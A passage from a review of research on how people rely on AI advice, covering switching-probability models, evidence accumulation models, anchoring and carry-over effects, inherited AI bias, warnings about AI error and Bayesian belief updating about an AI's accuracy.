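With 16 labels, τ can be estimated almost directly from cases where the AI is wrong, because few people would make the same mistake by coincidence. In a yes-or-no decision, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, so the estimate depends more on knowing how accurate people are without the AI.

Real mistakes are also less evenly spread than the model assumes. A distorted dog may look like a bear to both the person and the AI, and the model would count some of these shared mistakes as influence. The error is fairly small with 16 labels. If a third of a person's mistakes matched the AI's, someone who ignored the AI would appear to have a τ of about 0.08 on the cases where the AI was wrong.

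Tejeda and colleagues estimated 36 values of τ, one for each combination of the person's three levels of confidence, four ranges of AI confidence and three AIs of different accuracy. They let these values differ from person to person and assumed that they were scattered around a group average.

Within each combination, τ is the same whether the AI is right or wrong. Berger and colleagues instead use separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, which matters if people can spot the AI's mistakes by looking at the photograph again. If a person and an AI are each right 70 per cent of the time alone, the acceptance rates in the earlier example (60 per cent for right advice and 40 for wrong) give a joint accuracy of 74 per cent. With 16 labels, a single τ that matches the person's overall agreement with the AI predicts only 70 per cent. This may be one reason why Tejeda and colleagues'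 model, when tested on answers it had not been fitted to, somewhat underestimated how much the AI helped.

A rule with a single τ can still produce selective reliance if τ depends on the AI's confidence. *AI-supported clinical decision-making*, a simulation of doctors working with an AI, uses the same switching rule. For a doctor with medium trust in the AI, τ is 0.69 when the AI's confidence is 0.8 and 0.10 when its confidence is 0.3. Because the simulated AI is usually confident when right and unconfident when wrong, these doctors reject most of its errors without having to recognise them.

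### Inferred and observed switching

Sixty online workers took part in the recommendation-first experiment. Each judged 192 photographs with an AI and 64 without, in alternating blocks. Another 75 people took part in a judgement-first experiment with 192 photographs, in which the experimenters could see directly when someone switched answers. In both experiments, each person worked with one of three AIs. One was less accurate than people on average, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate. Nobody was told how accurate their AI was, but everyone saw the right answer after each photograph.

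The switching probabilities inferred from the first experiment had the same pattern as the switching observed in the second. People switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate overall. The sizes of the probabilities differed somewhat, and Tejeda and colleagues describe the match as qualitative. Final accuracy was also similar. With the three AIs, it was 57, 62 and 68 per cent in the recommendation-first experiment and 56, 61 and 65 per cent in the other.

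This is good evidence that the method recovers the main features of how people rely on an AI, but it compares groups, so it doesn't show that the model can tell whether a particular person switched on a particular photograph. The fitting treats the model's best guesses about the hidden answers as data, so the stated uncertainty about τ is probably too small. It also forces τ to run in order across the three levels of the person's confidence, so the link between low confidence and switching is partly built in. (The appendix has τ rising with confidence, the opposite of the results, which is presumably a slip.) The judgement-first experiment gives better evidence for the link, because there the researchers counted switches directly.

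### How well people used the advice

To judge whether people had relied on the AI sensibly, Tejeda and colleagues kept each person's estimated skill and confidence fixed and calculated how well other sets of switching probabilities, or policies, would have performed. Under the best possible policy, a person always takes the advice at some combinations of confidence and never at others. They also generated policies at random, and the average policy people used was in or near the top 10 per cent of these.

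A policy can beat nine-tenths of random policies and still fall well short of the best, because many random policies are absurd, such as taking the AI's least confident suggestions when sure of one's own answer. People working with the weakest AI did better than they did alone, even though it was less accurate than they were. This is stronger evidence, because it is possible only if they took its advice selectively. They had the chance to do so because, on the most distorted photographs, the person and the AI had opposite levels of confidence in about a third of cases.

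*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023), a review by two of the same researchers, describes the strategy as close to optimal. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, however, notes that people often underweight or ignore valuable advice, and *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* describes operators of automated aids as often doing worse than a statistically ideal model. The photograph task was unusually favourable, as Tejeda and colleagues acknowledge. Most people are experts at recognising everyday objects, and the feedback let them learn when the AI was reliable, whereas a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a loan was a mistake.

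### What response times add

The switching probability, τ, describes how often the AI's answer replaces the person's own, but not how this happens. The model assumes that a person decides alone and then considers the advice, but someone who reads the advice first and looks for reasons to accept it could have the same τ. Response times can help distinguish the two.

Evidence accumulation models explain choices and response times together. They treat a decision as a running total of evidence, and the person responds when the total reaches a threshold. The starting point is the total before the person has looked at the case, and the rate is how fast the total grows. If the total starts at 1, the threshold is 4 and the rate is 2 units per second, the decision takes 1.5 seconds. The models add a "non-decision time" for taking in the screen and pressing a key. Raising the threshold makes people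 slower but more accurate, because random fluctuations in the evidence have more time to cancel out.

The two common designs are the diffusion model and the race model. In a diffusion model, a single total of evidence moves up or down between two thresholds, one for each answer, so evidence for one answer is evidence against the other. In a race model, each answer has its own total, and the person chooses the answer whose total reaches its threshold first.

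An AI's recommendation could affect the decision at any of these points. It could start the total closer to the recommended answer, change how the person gathers evidence from the case, or make them less cautious, so that they settle for less evidence. The table shows what a diffusion model predicts in an invented example. Without advice, the total starts midway between thresholds 2 units apart and drifts towards the right answer at 1 unit per second, with random noise whose standard deviation is 1 unit after a second. The times are averages in seconds and exclude non-decision time.

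| Effect of the advice | Right answers, AI right | Right answers, AI wrong | Time to accept right advice | Time to reject wrong advice | Time to accept wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Head start of 0.4 towards the AI's answer | 96% | 71% | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Rate shifted by 0.55 towards the AI's answer | 96% | 71% | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Less caution (thresholds 1.2 apart) | 77% | 77% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

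The head start and the change in rate produce the same choices, so counting how often people agree with the AI cannot distinguish them. They differ most clearly in the last column. If the advice gives people a head start, they accept wrong advice quickly because they begin close to it. If it changes the rate instead, they accept wrong advice slowly because what they see on the screen supports the other choice.

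Less caution increases the effect of a head start, though it doesn't move answers towards the AI by itself. With the same head start of 0.4 but thresholds only 1.2 apart, the person would accept 64 per cent of wrong advice, up from 29 per cent. A deadline could therefore make people follow an AI more often without changing how strongly they weigh its answer.

A head start isn't necessarily a bias. If all the cases are equally difficult, 0.4 is the head start that Bayes' theorem gives in this example for an AI that is right 69 per cent of the time. A head start of 0.8 for the same AI would correspond to an AI weight (β) of 2.

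Researchers can let advice affect several parts of the model at once and see which effects the data support. *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training*, a study of people who learned a visual task in pairs, let a human partner's choice affect both the starting point and the rate. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes that people used to fluent AI output start so close to accepting a suggestion that they barely check it, and that showing them contradictions would return the starting point to neutral. However, the best test of how automated advice enters a decision supports a different mechanism.

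### Advice as a brake on the other answer

The test comes from *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, in which Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues had 24 people do a simulated air traffic control task. Each person made 2,400 decisions over two sessions about whether pairs of aircraft would pass too close to each other. For half of the decisions, they had an automated aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. People working alone were about as accurate as the aid. The experimenters warned them that accepting wrong advice would have much worse consequences than rejecting right advice.

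People were 94 per cent accurate when the aid was right, compared with 89 per cent on matching cases without it. Accuracy fell to 73 per cent when the aid was wrong. Correct answers were no faster with right advice (2.08 seconds with the aid and 2.03 without), but people who correctly rejected wrong advice took 2.48 seconds, about half a second longer than on matching cases without the aid.

Strickland and colleagues fitted a race model with one total for "conflict" and one for "no conflict". Advice could speed up the total for the answer it recommended (excitation), slow down the total for the other answer (inhibition), or both. They found strong inhibition and only weak excitation. The size of the effect divided by its uncertainty was between 9.8 and 13.2 for inhibition and between 2.1 and 2.7 for excitation.

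Inhibition of the answer the aid did not recommend accounts for the response times. When the aid is right, this inhibition prevents errors but does not speed up correct responses. When the aid is wrong, people who still answer correctly take longer because the right answer was inhibited. A person who uses advice only in this way still needs evidence from the aircraft before responding.

The aid hardly changed people's thresholds. Strickland and colleagues also fitted a version of the model in which thresholds could move with the recommendation, which is equivalent there to a head start, and found no support for it. This counts against the idea that automated advice generally works through the starting point. A chatbot's fluent prose could still work that way, however, and the warning about accepting errors gave people in this task a reason to keep looking at the aircraft.

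People who gained more accuracy from right advice also tended to lose more from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79). This suggests that they differed mainly in how much they used the aid, and less in how well they could tell when it was wrong.

How people use an aid depends on its accuracy. In a later study with the same task, *Automated decision aids* (2023), people treated an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time mostly as an adviser. When the aid was right 95 per cent of the time, they also accumulated evidence directly from its recommendation, and those who did so more tended to trust the aid more. According to Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, people rely largely on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is better. Many AIs in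 use in 2026 are more accurate than the people they advise, so excitation may now be more common than inhibition. Excitation also carries more risk, because enough of it could trigger a response before the person has examined the case.

### Whether people are more cautious with an AI

The same kind of model can compare an AI with a human adviser. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), members of the public looked at X-rays, each with advice saying "fractured" or "not fractured", and pressed a key to agree or disagree. Each of the two experiments had 46 participants. The advice supposedly came from an AI in one block and from people in the other. The human advisers were supposedly fellow participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second. The advice was right in 60 to 67 per cent of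 cases.

People responded more slowly to the AI's advice than to the other source's, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. They agreed with both sources equally often in the first experiment. In the second, they agreed with the AI slightly less often on some images, such as those where it correctly said there was no fracture (88 per cent against 92).

The fitted rates depended on the X-ray, not on the adviser. In the first experiment, they were 4.0 for agreeing and 2.1 for disagreeing when the advice was right, and 1.5 for agreeing and 4.1 for disagreeing when it was wrong. The table shows the distance from the starting point to the threshold.

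| Experiment and adviser | Advice right: agree | Advice right: disagree | Advice wrong: agree | Advice wrong: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, other participants | 3.51 | 3.68 | 2.58 | 4.43 |
| First, AI | 3.90 | 3.83 | 2.84 | 4.57 |
| Second, radiologists | 4.18 | 3.13 | 2.90 | 4.23 |
| Second, AI | 4.37 | 3.01 | 3.03 | 4.43 |

Van Maanen and colleagues conclude that people are more cautious with an AI, based on the finding that most of the distances are larger for AI advice. The first experiment supports this fairly well, with probabilities of 82 to 99 per cent that the distance is larger for AI advice. In the second, the probabilities range from 31 to 83 per cent, which is weak evidence.

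They also report a much larger head start for agreeing, whoever the adviser is. This is harder to accept because the head start in the table clearly depends on whether the advice is right, which it can't do if people set it before they examine the X-ray. In the second experiment, agreeing has the shorter distance when the advice is wrong, but disagreeing has the shorter distance when it is right. Strickland and colleagues kept thresholds the same for both kinds of aircraft pair because a person who already knew which kind they were looking at would have nothing left to decide. Averaged over right and wrong advice, the head start for agreeing is about 0.9 units in the first experiment and almost nothing in the second. The distances probably also reflect something else about how people processed the images.

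Every X-ray came with advice, so the experiments can't show how much either source changed the answers people would have given on their own. They do give some reason to doubt that people are less wary of advice when it comes from an AI.

People may also have preferences about which source to consult. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, asked 102 Colombian students whether they would turn to an AI or a person in 30 imagined situations. The researchers fitted a diffusion model to the students' slider responses, with negative rates favouring the AI. The average rate was −1.26 for factual questions and 0.70 for social ones. The starting point was 0.52, where 0.5 is neutral, and the distance between thresholds was similar for both kinds of question (2.94 and 3.37). On this reading, the students had no general leaning towards either source and decided according to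 the situation.

The response times are weak evidence for that conclusion. They include the time spent reading the situation and moving a slider, and the estimated non-decision time was 2.4 seconds, compared with less than 0.2 in the X-ray experiments. The AI was also always on the left. The preference is plausible without the model, but it is about whom students would ask, and nobody in the study received advice on a case.

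### What these methods need

Both approaches to measuring the AI's influence need cases that people judge without it. Each person judged 64 such cases in the photograph experiment and 1,200 in the air traffic experiment. A hospital or bank could collect them by withholding the recommendation on a random sample of cases, though if the AI is accurate, people would lose useful advice on those cases. People's judgments without the AI also have to match what they would have decided if they had never used it. Green and Chen's experiment on loans and defendants suggests that they may not, because people's own estimates seemed to improve after they had seen the AI's earlier figures.

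The AI's errors are often the most informative cases, and a good AI makes few of them. An AI that is right 90 per cent of the time makes 120 errors in 1,200 decisions, but one that is right 99 per cent of the time makes only 12. Probe trials can add more errors, as long as they don't become so frequent that people notice the AI has got worse.

Evidence accumulation models also limit which tasks researchers can use. *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling* (Boag, Innes and colleagues, 2025) says that the standard versions apply when one uninterrupted decision leads to one response and researchers can measure precisely when that response begins. Judging a pair of aircraft in two seconds meets these conditions, but the work of a doctor who reads a patient's notes, opens the AI's explanation, takes a phone call and returns to the scan does not, even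 if the software records the time accurately.

Even with suitable data, changing one parameter can have the same effect as changing another. In a race model, a total that starts at 1 with a threshold of 4 behaves the same as one that starts at 0 with a threshold of 3, because both have 3 units to go. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of these models in traffic research, makes the same point about models with a single threshold and adds that people's expectations may also affect the rate at which the total grows. Whether a shorter distance is a "head start" or "less caution" is therefore a matter of interpretation. The best guide is whether the distance is shorter only for the AI's answer, which suggests a head start, or for every answer, which suggests less caution.

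The units are arbitrary too. Doubling every rate, threshold and source of variation leaves the predictions unchanged, so researchers have to fix one value, usually the variability of a rate, at 1. A rate of 4.0 in the X-ray study therefore can't be compared with a rate of −1.26 in the study of students.

Time spent reading the advice also complicates the inference. The air traffic model used one non-decision time per person for decisions with and without the aid. If reading the recommendation took a fifth of a second and excitation saved a fifth of a second, the two would cancel out, and the model could underestimate the excitation. In the X-ray study, non-decision time couldn't differ between advisers, so any extra time spent taking in the AI's label would look like caution.

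Finally, all the fitted models pool cases of the same kind, which assumes that people treat the first and the last alike. But in the air traffic experiment, inhibition was weaker in the second session. The photograph experiment gave people feedback after every answer, which could have changed how they used the AI, yet its model uses one set of switching probabilities throughout. Someone who ignored the AI for the first 96 photographs and copied it for the next 96 would get a τ of about 0.5, which would be wrong for both halves.

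## What carries over from earlier cases to the next decision

Earlier cases can affect a decision in at least three ways. A person's last answer may pull the next one towards it. The person may pick up a decision habit, such as a lower threshold for calling a sample diseased. The AI's record may also change how much the person trusts it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes reliance as dynamic because people adapt their beliefs about an AI and those beliefs can guide later reliance.

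A model must store different information for each of the three kinds of carryover, which an experimenter can tell apart by changing the previous case or switching off the AI.

| What carries over | What a model must keep track of | If only the previous answer changes | If the AI is switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last answer | Recent answers, with older ones counting less | The next decision changes | The effect continues |
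| A decision habit | The person's own rule or routine for judging cases | Little changes | The effect continues until the habit changes |
| Trust in the AI | How accurate the person thinks the AI is | Little changes | The effect stops |

### Previous decisions

Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, tested whether people's earlier decisions influenced their later ones. Nobody in the study saw an AI's recommendation. The main data are 26,174 decisions by 117 reviewers of applications to a graduate programme at a large American university. Reviewers scored applicants from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted a score of 2 or 3 as an acceptance. They treated a committee's final decision on each applicant as the right answer.

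Echterhoff and colleagues trained a support vector machine (SVM), a standard type of classifier, to predict admissions from 305 facts about each applicant. It was right 98 per cent of the time. Its inputs don't include the order in which a reviewer read the files, so the order can't affect its predictions. The longer it had been since a reviewer last accepted someone, the less the SVM's output supported the reviewer's current decision. The researchers think a run of weak applicants makes an average one look good, so reviewers accept people they should reject.

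That would be a contrast effect, in which judgements move away from earlier ones, whereas an anchor pulls judgements towards itself. The paper's measure of bias shows the opposite of a contrast effect. The correlation between the number of decisions since the last acceptance and the current decision was −0.25, so reviewers were less likely to accept an applicant after a long run of rejections.

Differences between reviewers could produce such a correlation without any carry-over. Suppose lenient reviewers accept half of their applicants, strict reviewers accept a tenth, and each group makes half of the decisions, with everyone judging each file on its merits. The strict reviewers have long runs of rejections and will probably reject the next applicant too, so pooling all the decisions over a long series gives a correlation of −0.22. Strict reviewers could also explain the SVM result, because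 they make most of the decisions that follow a long run of rejections and reject more of the people the committee goes on to admit. Reviewers also chose the order of their files, so some may have left the difficult ones until last.

A better test would put the files in random order and compare each reviewer's decisions on similar files after an acceptance and after a rejection.

The study represents a reviewer's anchored state in two ways. The simpler one is a probability that depends only on x, the number of decisions since the last acceptance:

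probability of being anchored = 1 − λe^(−λx)

The researchers fit λ to the data. If λ were 0.5, the probability of being anchored would be 0.50 just after an acceptance, 0.70 after one rejection and 0.96 after five. The model would therefore treat almost everyone as anchored after a handful of rejections.

To correct past decisions, a computer uses this probability to randomly label each one "anchored" or "not anchored". The corrected decision is an acceptance if the reviewer accepted the applicant, or if the decision was labelled "anchored" and the SVM would accept. This rule can turn a rejection into an acceptance but not the reverse, so it can't fix the mistake the researchers describe, which is accepting weak applicants after a run of rejections.

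The correction raised agreement with the committee by about 2 percentage points and moved the correlation from −0.25 to −0.24. The gain came from applicants the committee had admitted, for whom agreement rose from 90 to 97 per cent. But the SVM agreed with the committee more often than the reviewers did, so using it to overrule some of their rejections could raise agreement even if nobody was anchored. A fairer test would compare the correction with overruling the same number of rejections chosen at random.

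In a second task, 90 online workers read product reviews and said whether each product interested them. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the reviewer's rating. With the reviews in random order, the correlation was −0.22. The correction raised agreement by about 5 points overall, and from 81 to 87 per cent for badly rated products. The printed rule can't produce that second rise, because it adds acceptances, which can only lower accuracy on products that people should reject. Either the correction worked differently from the printed rule, or the two figures come from different sets of decisions.

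The other representation is an LSTM, a neural network that processes a series step by step and carries a set of numbers forward. It learns to predict the person's next decision from their past decisions and the SVM's predictions. The researchers treat the numbers it carries forward as the person's anchored state. A second program uses this state to choose the next case, in order to keep anchoring low.

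The researchers tried two such programs on the product reviews. Both raised agreement by more than 7 points compared with random order, and the correlation shrank to −0.19 with one and −0.15 with the other. Simply alternating strong and weak cases raised agreement by 3 points and gave a correlation of −0.20. For ethical reasons, they did not try reordering real applications.

Reordering the cases is an appealing remedy because it leaves every decision to the person. However, the correlation is a poor test of whether it works, because reordering changes the correlation directly. If strong and weak cases alternate, someone who judges every case correctly will have a correlation of +1. The rise in agreement is better evidence, although the programs may have chosen reviews that were easier to classify. Someone can also be uninterested in a well-reviewed book without making a mistake.

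The LSTM's internal numbers may reflect anything that helps to predict the next decision, including the person's strictness, taste and tiredness. Accurate forecasts alone therefore don't show that one decision influences the next.

### First impressions

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) varied the order in which people encountered an AI's strengths and weaknesses. Their 110 participants, all students, used an AI tool that searched cooking videos for actions, objects and places. Their task was to check whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the AI recognised well, and four involved things it often missed or misidentified. About half the students started with the AI's strengths and the rest with its weaknesses. Within each group,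 about half also saw explanations of the AI's results.

Students who saw the AI's strengths first got more of the rules wrong, by about half a standard deviation, which Nourani and colleagues attribute to automation bias. Students who saw its weaknesses first underestimated the AI's accuracy on the things it recognised well, and were less confident in those estimates.

The underestimation is the better evidence for a lasting first impression. These students had worked on the AI's strengths last, shortly before answering questions about its accuracy. If recent cases had counted most, they should have rated its strengths more highly than the other group did. But the students chose their own searches, so a bad start may also have changed what evidence they collected later. In that case, they could have weighed all their evidence correctly and still ended up with a lower opinion of the AI.

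The difference in errors has other possible explanations. Students who saw the AI's strengths first reached the rules it handled badly towards the end of a 20-minute task, when they may have been tired. The others may have learned early on to watch the videos closely and kept doing so, which would be a carry-over of habit rather than trust. Replacing the tool halfway through with one that students believed was unrelated would help to distinguish habit from trust, because a checking habit should carry over to the new tool more than an opinion of the old one would.

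Explanations made no detectable difference to the number of errors, but they made students more confident when predicting whether the AI would match particular video frames to a search. Their predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Beck and colleagues found no such effect in their emissions task, perhaps because early errors are harder to notice in a company's tables than in a cooking video. An earlier study by Nourani and others, which the 2021 paper describes, fits this explanation. In that study, a bad first impression lowered trust among people who knew the subject, while novices adjusted their trust as they went along. The paper also cites Kim and colleagues, who found that early errors reduced reliance and later ones reduced it only temporarily.

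### Errors that continue after the AI is gone

Trust in an AI's answers can't directly affect a decision when there is no answer to see. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used this to test whether people learn an AI's mistakes. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples with dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample was positive for a fictitious disease if most of its cells were dark. The rule was reversed for the other half, but the description below uses the first version. Everyone had to pass a short practice test before starting.

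A simulated AI labelled each sample "positive" or "negative". It was right on every sample except those with 40 per cent dark cells, which it always called positive. In the first two experiments, it was therefore wrong on 10 of 60 samples. The experimenters put none of the errors among the first ten samples of the first experiment, so that people would not lose trust in the AI straight away.

In the second experiment, 199 people judged 60 samples with or without the AI, and then everyone judged 25 more without it. On the samples the AI got wrong, people using it made errors 35 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people working alone. Once nobody had the AI, the rates were 18 and 5 per cent. In the third experiment, people who started with the AI made errors on 37 per cent of these samples while using it and 33 per cent afterwards. Practising without the AI first didn't protect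 the others, whose error rate rose from 7 per cent when working alone to 37 per cent with the AI.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remained. People may have stopped looking carefully and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI.

The pattern of errors suggests that people were following a new rule rather than being careless. Careless people should also have made mistakes on samples with 60 per cent dark cells, which are just as close to an even split, but after the AI was gone participants got only 1 or 2 per cent of those wrong. The second phase also included samples that were exactly half dark and half light. Carelessness would not favour either answer on these, but people who had used the AI gave the answer in line with its bias 58 per cent of the time in the second experiment and 74 per cent in the third, against 43 and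 53 per cent in the comparison groups.

These results suggest that some people had lowered their threshold for a positive result from 50 per cent dark cells to between 30 and 40 per cent. A model would need a decision threshold that changes with experience. The answer to the previous case is unlikely to explain the errors, because different kinds of sample were mixed together and the errors were concentrated on one kind.

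People probably differ widely around these averages. In the third experiment, the error rate after the AI was gone had a mean of 33 per cent and a standard deviation of 38 points. This would happen if many people made almost none of the AI's errors and a minority made most of them.

Believing that the AI was accurate doesn't fully explain why participants copied its errors. In the first two experiments, people who copied more errors also rated the AI as more accurate, but the copying could have caused the higher ratings, since someone who accepts a wrong label has no reason to count it as a mistake. There was no such link in the third experiment, where 81 per cent of participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations.

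### Warnings about AI error

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, used the same task to test whether warnings help. In the first experiment, they told some of the 175 students that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80 per cent were correct, and gave the rest no figure. In the second and third experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third also had a group that read the warning but never used the AI. The table shows how often participants made errors on the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

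| Experiment | Group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Told that 20% of answers are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First | Told that 80% are correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | Warning, but never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

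The second experiment gives the clearest support for warnings. Warned participants made about half as many errors once the AI was off, and the overall difference between the groups was statistically significant. In the first experiment, the only significant difference within any one part of the task was between the "20 per cent wrong" group and the group given no figure, late in the phase with the AI. The groups did not differ significantly once the AI was off. The "20 per cent wrong" and "80 per cent correct" groups did not differ significantly from each other at any stage, so the evidence that the first wording works better is weak.

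In the third experiment, the warning hardly changed how often people followed the AI's errors. Vicente and Matute conclude that it did reduce the errors people made afterwards, because the unwarned group differed significantly from the group that had never used the AI and the warned group did not. But the warned group's error rate was 9 points above the no-AI group's and 9 points below the unwarned group's, and neither difference was significant. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the warning reduced later errors.

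Warnings also did not significantly change how people classified the evenly split samples in the first two experiments. Warnings may lead people to copy fewer errors while the AI is on, which would leave them with less to unlearn. But there is no good evidence that warnings change a rule people have already picked up.

People's beliefs about the AI's overall accuracy again explain little. In the first experiment, students who had received no figure estimated that 22 per cent of its answers were wrong. Their estimate was closer to the true rate of 17 per cent than either other group's, yet they copied the most errors. They may have known roughly how often the AI was wrong without knowing which samples it got wrong.

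### An assistant that is always wrong

In these experiments the AI was right five times out of six. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when an AI is wrong every time. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

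In the first experiment, 123 students were told the right answer after each conversation, and in the second, 128 students received no feedback. The fifth question in both was one the student had felt unsure about. In the third experiment, with 420 students, feedback was assigned at random. Its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the chatbot always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how often students ended up agreeing with the chatbot in the fifth conversation.

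| Experiment | Feedback | Chatbot right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (unsure) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second (unsure) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third (sure and right) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third (sure and right) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, students relied much less on a chatbot that had always been wrong. Without it, the chatbot's record made no significant difference.

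Unchanged reliance without feedback isn't necessarily a bias. Students answered only about half of the original questions correctly, so they often didn't know enough to notice that the chatbot was wrong. But they did have some evidence of its errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, students without feedback who disagreed with the chatbot switched to its answer 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. They had rejected many of its false claims, but this didn't make them more sceptical of it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. A model that lowered trust after every disagreement would therefore not fit this result.

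Even with feedback, 61 per cent of the unsure students accepted the answer of a chatbot that had been wrong four times out of four. Some might have changed their answers anyway, since the researchers estimated that people this unsure would switch about 40 per cent of the time by chance. When there are only two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because people can choose the other answer, but most of these students didn't.

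Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint giving the AI's answer. When participants received feedback, 25 per cent adopted the hint if earlier hints had been right, and 6 per cent if they had been wrong. Conversations were more persuasive than hints, but the main analysis found no clear sign that a good record mattered more in conversations than with hints. This suggests that people were mainly learning how accurate the AI's answers were. A model could represent this as a belief about the AI's accuracy, without a separate term for rapport.

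The fourth experiment compared the chatbot with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. When people disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, they switched to the chatbot's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's 50 per cent. In the fifth conversation, people agreed with the chatbot 90 per cent of the time if it had always been right until then and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people lose it more than they gain it. But the chatbot with the good record was always right in the first conversation and right only half the time in the fifth, so a simple comparison of the two understates the growth in trust. In an unplanned comparison that allowed for this, agreement rose from 74 to 90 per cent.

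It is hard to infer the effects of long exposure from these experiments, because the five conversations lasted only about a minute each and took place in a single session. Over months of use, people might learn to spot a bad assistant, or they might stop checking its answers. Another limitation is that participants earned nothing extra for right answers.

An assistant that works well until something changes is more common than one that is always wrong. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), the AI's quality changes partway through a series, and the researchers measure performance just before the change and in two later periods. If people keep trusting an AI that has got worse, their performance should drop right after the change and recover only as they notice its errors.

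## How beliefs about the AI change from one decision to the next

A model of how reliance on an AI changes needs something that persists between cases, such as a belief about the AI's accuracy, and a rule for updating it. The main models differ in what evidence they use, how far one case can move the belief, and what behaviour they predict. Researchers have fitted them to very different data, so a good fit means something different for each model.

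### The current belief as an anchor

In the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in full in 1992, a person's current belief is an anchor. As Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues describe the model in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, people who give an estimate after each piece of evidence start from their current position and adjust it according to how strongly the new evidence confirms or disconfirms it.

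The size of the adjustment also depends on the starting position. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect. The higher the current belief, the more bad news lowers it and the less good news raises it. In a simple version:

after good news: new belief = old belief + strength × (1 − old belief)

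after bad news: new belief = old belief − strength × old belief

Suppose someone starts with a belief of 0.60 that an AI is good enough to rely on, then sees one success and one error, each with a strength of 0.5. If the success comes first, the belief rises to 0.80 and then halves to 0.40. If the error comes first, it falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.65. The later evidence counts for more, which psychologists call a recency effect.

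In this version, the gap between the final beliefs in the two orders equals the product of the two strengths (here 0.25), whatever the person believed at the start. Stronger conflicting evidence should therefore produce a larger order effect. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found this pattern in its experiments, and the recency effect remained even after training meant to help people understand the task. Two successes, by contrast, lead to the same belief in either order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) derives the same prediction for auditors, who gather evidence piece by piece.

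Much of the research using the model concerns accounting, and *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) reviews it. An AI's track record is a different kind of evidence, and it isn't clear that the model describes how people respond to it. In the cooking-video experiment by Nourani and colleagues, students who saw the AI's weaknesses first still underrated its strengths at the end, although they had seen those strengths more recently. However, Hogarth and Einhorn expected early evidence to count for more in long series of simple items, and the students' task may have been closer to that.

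### Counting successes and failures

The usual benchmark for learning an AI's accuracy is the Beta-Bernoulli rule, which is Bayes' theorem applied to a series of hits and misses:

new belief = (S × p + successes) ÷ (S + trials)

Here p is the person's starting belief about the AI's accuracy, and S is the number of earlier cases this belief counts as. Someone who starts at 70 per cent with S = 10 reasons as if they had seen seven right answers and three wrong ones. After one error, their belief falls to 7 ÷ 11, or 64 per cent. If the AI gets three of the first ten cases right, the belief falls to 10 ÷ 20, or 50 per cent. For someone with the same starting belief but S = 2, it would fall to 37 per cent. Both people have followed the rule correctly, so slow learning isn't a bias in itself.

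This rule gives the same answer regardless of the order of the outcomes, unlike the belief-adjustment model. Later outcomes also move the belief less than equally surprising earlier ones, because the total in the denominator keeps growing.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) compared people with this benchmark in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants, all American adults, used what looked like one AI for three tasks. It was right 30 per cent of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60 per cent at planning a day's travel and 90 per cent at answering questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied, and each participant did ten trials per task, for a total of 7,200 trials. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw whether the AI was right. They then estimated the chance, from 0 to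 100, that it would be right next time.

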